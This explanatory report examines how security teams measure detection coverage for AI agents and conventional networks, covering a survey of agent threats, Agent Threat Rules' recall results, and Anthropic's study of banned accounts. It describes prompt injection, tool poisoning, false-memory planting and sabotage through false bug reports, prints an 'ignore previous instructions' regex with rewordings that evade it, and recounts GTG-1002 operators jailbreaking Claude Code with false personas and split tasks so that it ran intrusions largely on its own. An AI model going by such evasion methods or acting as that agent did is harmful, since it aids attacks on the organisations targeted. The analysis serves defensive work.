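Some cells are empty because the company ran out of time, but others are hard to fill because researchers have produced little test material. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells. The rows are seven layers of an agent system. The columns divide attacks by the time between planting them and the harm they cause:

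- T1: the harm occurs in the same call to the model.
- T2: it occurs later in the same session.
- T3: it occurs in a later session, usually through the agent's memory.
- T4: the delay has no connection to sessions. A backdoor in the model may wait for a trigger, or the agent's behaviour may drift gradually without any planted attack.

The table gives the number of papers that Chu assigned to each cell. "No defence" marks the seven cells for which Chu found no published defence:

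| Layer | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 13 | 9, no defence | 4, no defence | 6, no defence |
| Reasoning and planning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool use | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3, no defence |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1, no defence |
| Outside tools, packages and models | 8 | 3 | 1, no defence | 0, no defence |
| Governance, including logs | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

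The counts add up to 144 because a paper can appear in more than one cell. Chu says that three of the seven undefended cells contain documented attacks, but this is probably too low. Chu's three leave out the T4 cell for foundation models, even though the survey describes several backdoor attacks there. Six of the seven cells contain at least one paper, but the counts include papers on defences and benchmarks, so some of the six may not contain attacks.

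The empty cells also reflect one person's coding of published research. Chu did not measure agreement with a second coder and warns that any count could be off by one. A company may still be able to defend against a threat even where the grid lists no paper. For example, Chu's advice on dormant backdoors includes checking where a model's files came from, which would help in a cell marked as undefended.

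Chu also examined ten benchmarks and found none that tested T3 or T4 threats. AgentLAB, a benchmark outside that group, partly fills the gap. According to Baek and colleagues, its tests plant malicious memories and then exploit them in a later scenario. This is close to T3, and may qualify if the agent starts a new session in between. These tests don't cover backdoors hidden in the model.

Baek and colleagues also found that research concentrates on simpler settings. They examined 22 red-team studies that had released code, prompts or other materials. Sixteen tested only single agents, and seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed also used single agents. Most of these benchmarks come from the same studies, so the two counts aren't independent evidence. Work without public materials may also cover more. The bug-report agent works alone, so the shortage of multi-agent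 tests matters less for it than the limited coverage of attacks that persist between sessions.

MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases based on real MCP tools, has material the company can use for one of its three empty cells. The company would have to adapt some of the cases so that a poisoned tool description led to a faulty fix.

The two empty memory cells will take more work. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and trying to exploit it. A tester could file a bug report that gets the agent to save a false note, give the agent unrelated bugs in the next few sessions, and then assign a bug that should make it use the note. Each attempt would take at least six sessions, so 20 attempts in each of the two cells would take at least 240 sessions.

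## What detection coverage figures leave out

Some attacks may still succeed even if the company tests its bug-report agent thoroughly, so the company also needs detection rules. These search the agent's inputs, its tool calls or the computer's logs for signs of an attack and raise an alert. Security teams often summarise their rules by technique coverage, which shows only whether a rule exists for each attack technique.

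Software can calculate a detection coverage figure without any attack data. Rule authors tag each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to catch, and a tool documented by Timescale reads the tags, draws a coloured matrix and finds the gaps. A separate command checks whether the rules fire correctly, so a team that runs only the coverage command learns which rules it has but not whether they work.

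### Deployed rules that don't work

Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports on a study of 14,652 detections by the security vendor Conifers. In the average customer organisation, 47% of detections needed attention, although coverage dashboards showed them as deployed. Conifers found five kinds of problem:

- Logic bugs: the rule runs but can't match the attack, perhaps because one of its conditions can never be true.
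- Missing telemetry: the logs that the rule reads have changed format, stopped arriving or never arrived at all.
- Wrong source: the rule searches a table that doesn't contain the relevant events.
- Duplication: several rules catch the same behaviour, which adds alerts and maintenance but no coverage.
- Noise: the rule fires so often on harmless activity that analysts learn to ignore it.

The 47% includes duplicated and noisy rules that can still catch an attack, so it is not the share of rules that fail to fire. Conifers studied its own customers and recommends automating the work with AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Still, missing telemetry convincingly explains how a good rule can stop working without anyone editing it.

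Conifers also compared each organisation's detections with the threats it faced. On average, organisations had reliable detections for 64% of the ATT&CK techniques relevant to them. They had detections or some other form of visibility for 63% of the threats their own intelligence had flagged.

### Several ways to create a scheduled task

Even a rule that works may catch only one version of a technique. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense included the meaning of "coverage" among its research questions for 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the Center's answer, which starts by dividing each ATT&CK technique into implementations, or behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out incidental details of a procedure, such as the name of the attacker's file.

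Feffer's example is creating a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a set time or after a particular event. Attackers use scheduled tasks to restart their software after a reboot. They can create one with PowerShell, with the Windows program schtasks.exe, from an XML task definition, or by editing the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

Suppose a company's only rule for the scheduled task technique looks for schtasks.exe on the command line. The rule works, and its tag turns the technique's square green on the coverage map. An intruder who creates the task through PowerShell or edits the Registry directly never runs schtasks.exe, so the company gets no alert.

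Implementation coverage is the share of identified implementations that the rules can detect. In Feffer's illustration, a technique has eight implementations and the rules detect two, so implementation coverage is 25%. Across ten such techniques, a company would have a technique coverage of 100% and an implementation coverage of 25% (20 of 80). If it then wrote rules for the other six implementations of one technique, its implementation coverage would rise to 32.5%, but its technique coverage would stay at 100%.

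An alert for one tool doesn't show that a detection rule would catch others. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) makes this point about session enumeration, in which an intruder finds out who is logged in to which computers. Different tools do this in different ways.

The Center built its catalogue of implementations by combining ATT&CK's examples with Atomic Red Team, an open collection of small attack tests. A language model then broke this material into steps. The catalogue therefore depends on what people have documented and on how the model divided it. If somebody discovers four more ways to carry out Feffer's technique, coverage falls from 2/8 to 2/12 without any change in the company's defences.

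### Signals that attackers can change

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also scores each detection's quality by robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter the signal that a rule relies on. The idea comes from David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain". The Center's *Overview* explains that the pyramid relates types of indicator to how easily an attacker can evade detections based on them.

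The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid*, the documentation for an earlier version of the method, has five levels of robustness. The examples below are illustrations for scheduled tasks, not the Center's own ratings:

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short-lived value | The name of the attacker's task |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | Text found only in the attacker's program |
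| 3 | A tool already on the computer | The command line of schtasks.exe |
| 4 | Some implementations of the technique | The event Windows logs when its Task Scheduler service registers a task |
| 5 | The technique itself | A change to the Registry keys where Windows keeps its tasks |

An attacker can rename a task in seconds, but avoiding the level 4 signal takes more skill because it means bypassing the Task Scheduler service. The earlier version also recorded the signal's source, such as an ordinary application or the kernel (the core of the operating system).

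Precision is how well a signal separates malicious activity from harmless activity. Many ordinary programs create scheduled tasks to check for updates, so a rule that raised an alert for every new task would be robust but imprecise. Limiting the rule to tasks that run a program from a temporary folder would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could avoid it by choosing another folder.

The Center's new Detection Coverage Calculator automatically scores rules written in Sigma, an open format that works with many security products. It identifies the log fields each rule uses, looks up standard robustness and precision values for those fields in a "scoring dictionary", and compares the rule with the catalogue of implementations. The field-level data covers Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity in more detail.

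This makes the scores repeatable, but the calculator reads rules and doesn't carry out attacks. A well-written rule could score highly at a company where the logs it needs stopped arriving months ago. The company would have to run the attack or check its logs to find that fault.

### 144 Windows rules and Volt Typhoon

In its case study *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied this approach to 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It concluded that ATT&CK tags alone did not show the depth or quality of the rules' coverage. A follow-up examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for using tools already on its victims' computers. It found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

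A coverage map can mark a technique as covered even if the rule that detects it is imprecise or easy to evade. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Volt Typhoon*, the group of that name used Wevtutil, a standard Windows program, to extract information from event logs. Administrators use the same program, so a rule that fires whenever it runs would also flag legitimate use. The group also saved a stolen copy of ntds.dit, the database that holds a Windows network's accounts and password hashes, in C:\Windows\Temp. A rule that looked for the file in that folder would be precise, but the group could evade it by saving the copy somewhere else.

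The Center's measures are better than a count of tags because a team can use them to decide what to fix, whether by writing a rule for another implementation or by choosing a signal that is harder to avoid. However, they don't estimate how many intrusions a company will miss. Detecting 2/8 implementations may be adequate if intruders nearly always use those two, and even 6/8 could be poor if the rules omit the two most common ones.

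### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open collection of more than 400 rules for AI agents, shows an even larger gap between coverage and detection. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes the collection, whose format borrows from Sigma and from YARA, a language for describing malware. Each rule contains an attack pattern, the type of input to search and test cases. The input might be a message to the model, the arguments of a tool call or SKILL.md, the file that contains a skill's instructions.

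ATR has rules for all ten categories in OWASP's agentic list. It also covers 78 of the 85 techniques in SAFE-MCP, a taxonomy of attacks on MCP systems, which is 91.8%. These figures don't show how many attacks the rules would catch. For that, the project measures recall, the share of attacks in a test set that a detector flags. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Test set | Recall | Main content |
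|---|---|---|
| garak, in-the-wild jailbreaks | 98.0% | Jailbreak prompts that people shared online |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% | Competition entries that try to override a developer's instructions |
| garak, all probe families | 38.5% | A mixture of attacks and other tests of a model's weaknesses |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% | Harmful requests, with a separate archive of jailbreak prompts |
| HarmBench | 2.5% | Harmful requests |
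| AdvBench | 1.3% | Harmful requests |
| PromptBench | 0.0% | Ordinary tasks with misspelled or reworded instructions |
| PromptInject | 0.0% | Prompts that redirect a model or make it reveal its instructions |

### Why the results range from 0% to 98%

ATR relies on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A simplified rule might use this one:

`ignore (all |any )?(previous|prior) instructions`

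The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the question mark makes the word before "previous" or "prior" optional. The pattern matches "ignore all previous instructions" and "ignore prior instructions". It doesn't match "ignore any previous and following instructions" because of the extra words "and following". It also doesn't match "the guidance you received earlier no longer applies", which has the same meaning in different words.

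A detection rule author can add patterns for both sentences, but an attacker can keep rewording them. There are a limited number of known ways to create a scheduled task because the attacker has to get Windows to do it, but there is no comparable limit on the ways to phrase an instruction.

Pattern matching does well on jailbreaks from the internet because people copy successful prompts with small changes, and the same phrases keep appearing. The collection of these jailbreaks is also public, so rule authors can study it before the test. High recall on it is weaker evidence that the rules will catch new attacks than a good result on attacks the rule authors had never seen.

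The low figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are less worrying than they look, because a person who simply asks a chatbot how to make a weapon isn't trying to override its instructions. The request may contain nothing that an injection rule should match, and a company that wants to block it needs a content filter. The JailbreakBench result is harder to interpret because the benchmark has both a list of harmful requests and an archive of jailbreak prompts, and the archive is much closer to ATR's purpose.

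The two scores of 0.0% also mean different things. PromptBench mainly tests whether a model can still do a task, such as judging the tone of a review, when the instructions contain typos or unusual wording. A rule that flagged every misspelled instruction would be useless on a public bug tracker. But PromptInject tests goal hijacking directly, so missing all of its attacks is a serious failure. Help Net Security gives the percentages without sample sizes, so the strength of this evidence is unclear.

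None of the eight test sets consists mainly of poisoned tool descriptions, malicious skills or false memories. The results therefore provide little evidence about many of the attacks that distinguish agents from chatbots, or about much of what ATR contains. High recall on chatbot jailbreaks, for example, doesn't show whether the tool-poisoning rules work. InnerWarden's *ATR*, an early copy with 71 rules, had 22 for prompt injection, 11 for tool poisoning and 10 for manipulation of agents, which included goal hijacking.

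### The maintainer's reply

ATR's maintainer, Adam Lin, doesn't dispute the poor results. He told Help Net Security that "every rule in those evaluations passed its own true-positive/true-negative tests." These tests check that a rule matches examples of the attack and ignores harmless ones. A rule can pass them and still miss every differently worded attack, so a set of rules that all pass their tests can have a recall of zero.

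The project describes reworded attacks as a gap in its coverage. It recommends combining ATR with sandboxes, human review of risky actions, and credential brokering, in which a separate service holds the passwords so the agent never sees them. These defences can limit the damage even when no rule matches the text. Human review is the least dependable of them because Microsoft's red team bypassed it so often.

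Lin deserves credit for publishing the zeros, but the project's short descriptions are less informative. Socket's page on the software package, *agent-threat-rules*, repeats a claim of "97.1% recall on NVIDIA garak". The maintainer's funding request on Manifund gives the same recall for 666 garak samples. This figure is close to the 98.0% for in-the-wild jailbreaks and far above the 38.5% for all of garak's probe families, so it almost certainly refers only to the jailbreaks, but a buyer could easily think it covers all of garak.

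### More rules, similar recall

The number of rules has grown much faster than the headline recall figure. An earlier description on pkgstats lists 311 rules and a recall of 97.1%. Socket's page for version 3.0.5 lists 450 rules and the same recall. A copy of the Agent Threat Rules home page lists 652 rules and a recall of 98.0%. If the last figure also refers to the 666 samples, the rule set caught only about six more of them after more than doubling in size.

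The extra rules may have been worth writing. Recall was already 97.1%, which left only about 19 attacks to catch in that set, and the new rules may concern tools or skills that the set doesn't cover. The headline doesn't show whether they improved detection outside the set.

Recall can also change with the test set, even if the rules stay the same. A 23 May 2026 announcement in Open Collective's *Agent Threat Rules* gives a recall of 96.9% on 498 "real attack samples". The 97.1% figure came from different samples, so the lower recall doesn't show that the rules got worse.

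The effect is larger when a set mixes easy and hard attacks. If a tester combined 900 in-the-wild jailbreaks with 100 HackAPrompt entries, ATR would catch 94.8% of them at the reported rates. With the proportions reversed, it would catch 69.2%. A single recall figure is therefore of little use without the composition of the test set.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit updates its ATR rules weekly, and Cisco AI Defense uses a set of them in production. That suggests engineers at both companies found the rules useful, perhaps as one layer among several, but adoption doesn't raise the rules' recall or substitute for measuring it.

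### Text and actions

The three kinds of attack differ in how much they expose to a rule that searches text. Goal hijacking needs an instruction, and blunt instructions often contain familiar phrases. A malicious skill has to carry its payload somewhere, so a rule can search the skill's files for it, although the attacker can disguise it.

Sabotage can be much harder to spot. Someone might write in a bug report that a crash comes from an unnecessary length check and that deleting the check will fix it. If the claim is false, the agent may remove a protection against malicious input. The text looks like any other bug report, and matching it against a regular expression won't show whether the explanation is true.

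The Center's idea of robustness suggests checking what the agent does as well as what it reads. The agent has to open the credentials file before it can paste the contents into a comment, so a rule that detects this action would work however the attacker worded the request. The rule would also be precise for the bug-report agent, which has no reason to open the file, but not for an agent that uses credentials to deploy software. ATR's format allows such rules because it can search the arguments of tool calls. But an action rule wouldn't help much against the false bug report, because editing source code is the agent's normal work.

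### The cost of false alarms

A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without the number of false alarms. The Manifund page gives a false-positive figure of 0.20%. If this is the share of harmless inputs that ATR flags, the share of its alerts that are false still depends on how rare attacks are.

Suppose an agent reads 50,000 pieces of text a day, ten of which are attacks. A false-positive rate of 0.20% would produce about 100 false alarms. With a recall of 97.1%, the rules would catch nine or ten of the attacks, so only about one alert in 11 would be real. With the 38.5% recall for all of garak's probes, about one in 27 would be real. Analysts might start to ignore the alerts, as they do with the noisy rules in Conifers' study.

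The false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless material used for testing. A rule that never fires on ordinary conversation may fire constantly at a company that makes security software, where honest bug reports quote malicious commands. Such a company should measure false alarms on its own bug reports.

### What a coverage claim should report

The company could describe its rules for the bug-report agent by saying that they "cover prompt injection". A more useful claim would look like this, with invented results:

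| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Categories with at least one rule: 3 of OWASP's 10 |
| Variants tried | 60 injected bug reports: 20 with familiar phrases, 20 reworded and 20 encoded |
| Recall | Familiar 19 of 20, reworded 6 of 20, encoded 11 of 20 |
| False alarms | 9 from 3,000 harmless bug reports, or 0.3% |
| Versions | OWASP's list of December 2025; rules and agent as of 5 October 2026 |

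A coverage figure depends on the unit counted, because the same rules can cover all ten OWASP categories, 91.8% of SAFE-MCP techniques or a quarter of the known implementations. It also depends on the version of the taxonomy, as MITRE's split of Defense Evasion showed. The date of the test matters because the necessary logs may have stopped arriving since then.

Reports should give recall separately for each attack variant. In the example, the rules caught 36 of the 60 attacks, or 60%. But an attacker who learns that rewording works will reword every attempt, so the company should expect its rules to catch closer to 30% of them.

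## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts

Most of the attacks described so far targeted AI agents, but attackers also use AI as a tool against ordinary computer networks. The company that runs the AI may then have the best record of what they did. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It concluded that the number of techniques an attacker uses reveals little about how dangerous that attacker is, and that ATT&CK has no way to record an AI that runs an attack largely by itself.

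### From accounts to risk scores

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, the current version at the time. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques, apparently including subtechniques.

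That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques. Each technique an account used therefore seems to count as one observation, however often the account used it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds together ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. If each part ran from 0 to 10, a curious user with no bad intentions who ended up with a working computer worm might score 0, 8 and 6, which multiply to 0 but add up to 14. Guru and colleagues chose addition to keep such cases visible. A drawback is that this user would outrank a determined criminal who scored 7, 3 and 3. The researchers say the scores show how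 concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Preparing an attack and working inside a network

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or disguise their tools. Far fewer used it for lateral movement:

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
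| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 54 accounts in the last row had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker than being in this group. Part of the difference may come from the way the score works, since someone already inside a victim's network has more potential impact than someone still writing malware.

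The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a more capable version of Claude could have raised scores even if the kinds of attackers and requests had stayed the same. A rising share of a selected sample can't show that more attackers are using AI, although the researchers include that among their key findings.

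Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that attackers' use of AI shifted towards the later stages of an attack. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while use for phishing fell 8.6%. These modest changes will be hard to track in future data. Anthropic has expanded its detection of techniques associated with high scores, so its next sample may contain more of them even if attackers behave as before.

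### Sixteen techniques or twenty

The least skilled attackers in the sample used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The number of techniques was only weakly related to the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. They argue that AI now supplies skills that attackers used to need themselves, so a long list of techniques no longer separates strong attackers from weak ones.

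The "no longer" part of this claim lacks evidence, because the study has no comparable figures from before attackers had AI. The counts include only what people did with Claude, so a skilled attacker who writes their own malware and asks for help with one difficult step would appear to use few techniques. The selection of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic left out many minor accounts because it knew too little about them, the remaining accounts would be more alike than attackers in general.

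A weak correlation with ARiES could also mean that the score is a poor measure of danger. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, and the ranking of the accounts barely changed. That shows the ranking doesn't depend on their judgement of skill, but not that it puts the most dangerous attackers at the top. A better test would compare the scores with the damage victims suffered. Outsiders can't easily rescore the accounts, because Anthropic holds the conversations.

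Still, it is sensible not to rank attackers by counting techniques. A simple count gives a routine network scan the same weight as stealing every password in a company. MITRE built ATT&CK to describe behaviour, so any analysts who have used the count to rank skill have misused the framework.

ATT&CK can still help analysts tell attackers apart by which techniques they use. Credential dumping, web shells (hidden scripts that let an attacker control a web server) and logging in to other machines remotely were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Anthropic expects this signal to fade as more attackers use AI for these techniques.

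### GTG-1002

Anthropic's main example is a September 2025 espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which MITRE describes as probably linked to China. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools through MCP. They got past Claude's safety rules by giving it false personas and splitting the attack into separate tasks. The agent then searched for weaknesses, broke in, stole credentials and sorted the data, with human input at only a few points.

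GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics for it, similar to the counts for dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques.

MITRE's record of the campaign has 26 entries, counting subtechniques. None is from the Lateral Movement column, although MITRE writes in its summary that the attackers moved through their victims' networks. Guru and colleagues list two techniques from that column, remote login through SSH and the exploitation of remote services. They could examine the accounts directly, whereas MITRE mainly cites Anthropic's public report. Because the two teams' counts differ by four techniques for one famous attack, a difference of four between the least and most skilled attackers is weak evidence.

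Anthropic says that ATT&CK lacks identifiers for what made this group dangerous:

- An AI agent chains the stages of an attack together.
- It decides in real time what to do next.
- It carries out its decisions without human intervention.

The 13,873 observations can't show how common these behaviours are, because the researchers were extracting ATT&CK techniques and ATT&CK had no entries for them. The argument for new categories therefore depends largely on GTG-1002, which is a good example because a list of techniques looks the same whether a person typed every command or an agent worked on many targets at once. However, the attack was not fully autonomous, since according to MITRE a human reviewed and approved the agent's report on the stolen data before the data left the network.

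### What MITRE has added

MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK five weeks before Anthropic published its study, so that version can't have been a response to it. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing changes with MITRE, and version 20 followed in October. The table shows some of the AI-related material in the two versions:

| Version | Entry | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Query Public AI Services | Helps an attacker research targets |
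| 19 | Generate Content | Can produce phishing messages, fake documents, audio or video |
| 19 | Campaign record for GTG-1002 | Carries out much of an intrusion |
| 20 | Direct and Indirect Prompt Injection | Is the target |
| 20 | Campaign record for a breach of Mexican government systems | Assists an attacker |

The names of the prompt injection entries come from Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a guide for students. The entries add a kind of attack to ATT&CK that ATLAS already covered.

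The two techniques from version 19 help analysts record the preparation that dominates Anthropic's data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* explains that Generate Content also covers material written by hand, and that malicious code is classified elsewhere. Analysts therefore can't assume from the Generate Content label alone that an attacker used AI.

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) reports that one group, Kimsuky, used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target, and another, APT42, used them to find official email addresses. MITRE warns that targets can't see much of this activity. A company that included this technique in its coverage map might never be able to mark it as covered, however good its defences were. The AI provider can see the queries but often not the attack that follows.

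None of the techniques in the table indicates that an AI chose and linked the steps of an attack. The GTG-1002 record comes closest, but only in prose, so a search by technique won't find similar attacks. Anthropic wants ATT&CK to have cross-cutting categories, which could apply to a whole chain of techniques. MITRE's counts for version 20 include the same 15 tactics and types of entry as version 19, which suggests that it has not yet added these categories.

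*Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues that MITRE should extend ATLAS instead. ATLAS suits descriptions of how GTG-1002's operators manipulated Claude. But the operators attacked ordinary networks, whose defenders already use ATT&CK. Putting the new categories only in ATLAS would split the record of one intrusion between two matrices.

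The Mexican case shows why the missing information matters. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes what is probably the same campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a water utility. The AI identified a nearby system for controlling physical equipment, although the attacker's prompts hadn't mentioned such systems. ATT&CK has techniques for discovering systems on a network, but they don't record that the AI found this one without being asked. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* adds that current models don't give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, but can make those systems more visible to intruders already in the office network.

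### Recording the order of an attack

MITRE's record of GTG-1002 lists the techniques alphabetically, from Account Discovery to Valid Accounts, so a reader has to work out the order of the attack from the descriptions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* presents the attack in phases, starting with the choice of targets and then reconnaissance.

Attack Flow, a machine-readable format from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lets analysts record such a sequence. Each step is an action, usually with an ATT&CK technique attached, and arrows connect it to the steps that follow. Analysts can add conditions, such as the attacker having a valid password, and use AND and OR to show whether the attacker needed all of several things or only one.

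A simplified flow for GTG-1002, pieced together from MITRE's descriptions, might look like this:

1. The agent scans the target and finds a flaw that lets it misuse a server to send requests.
2. It writes an exploit for the flaw and uses it to get in.
3. It takes credentials from configuration files.
4. It uses credentials to log in to internal databases.
5. It collects the data and writes a report.
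6. A human approves the report, and the data leaves the network.

The flow shows a defender how the steps depend on each other. If the credentials in step 3 were the only way into the databases, protecting the configuration files would have prevented every later step. If the agent could also have used a password from somewhere else, the flow would have an OR before step 4, and the defender would need to block both routes. The list of techniques could be identical in both cases. MITRE used a similar graph of attack paths to find the chokepoints in its OpenClaw investigation.

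A flow takes more work to build than a list, because the analyst needs evidence for every link. Investigators may know that an intruder stole a password and opened a database without knowing whether the intruder used that password to get in. A wrong link could lead a defender to protect the wrong system.

Attack Flow also fills only part of the gap that Anthropic describes. An arrow from stolen credentials to a database login shows that one step led to the next, but the arrow would be the same whether the intruder was a human or an AI agent. Analysts can record when each action started and ended, and very short gaps between actions would suggest automation, but they wouldn't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense plans to work on more advanced analysis of attack flows in 2026, according to its *2025 Impact Report*.

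A separate field could record whether a human or the model chose each step, as with the cause of an incident. In the Mexican water utility case, an analyst with access to the prompts could mark the discovery of the control system as the model's choice. The utility's staff, working only from network logs, would probably have to enter "unknown".
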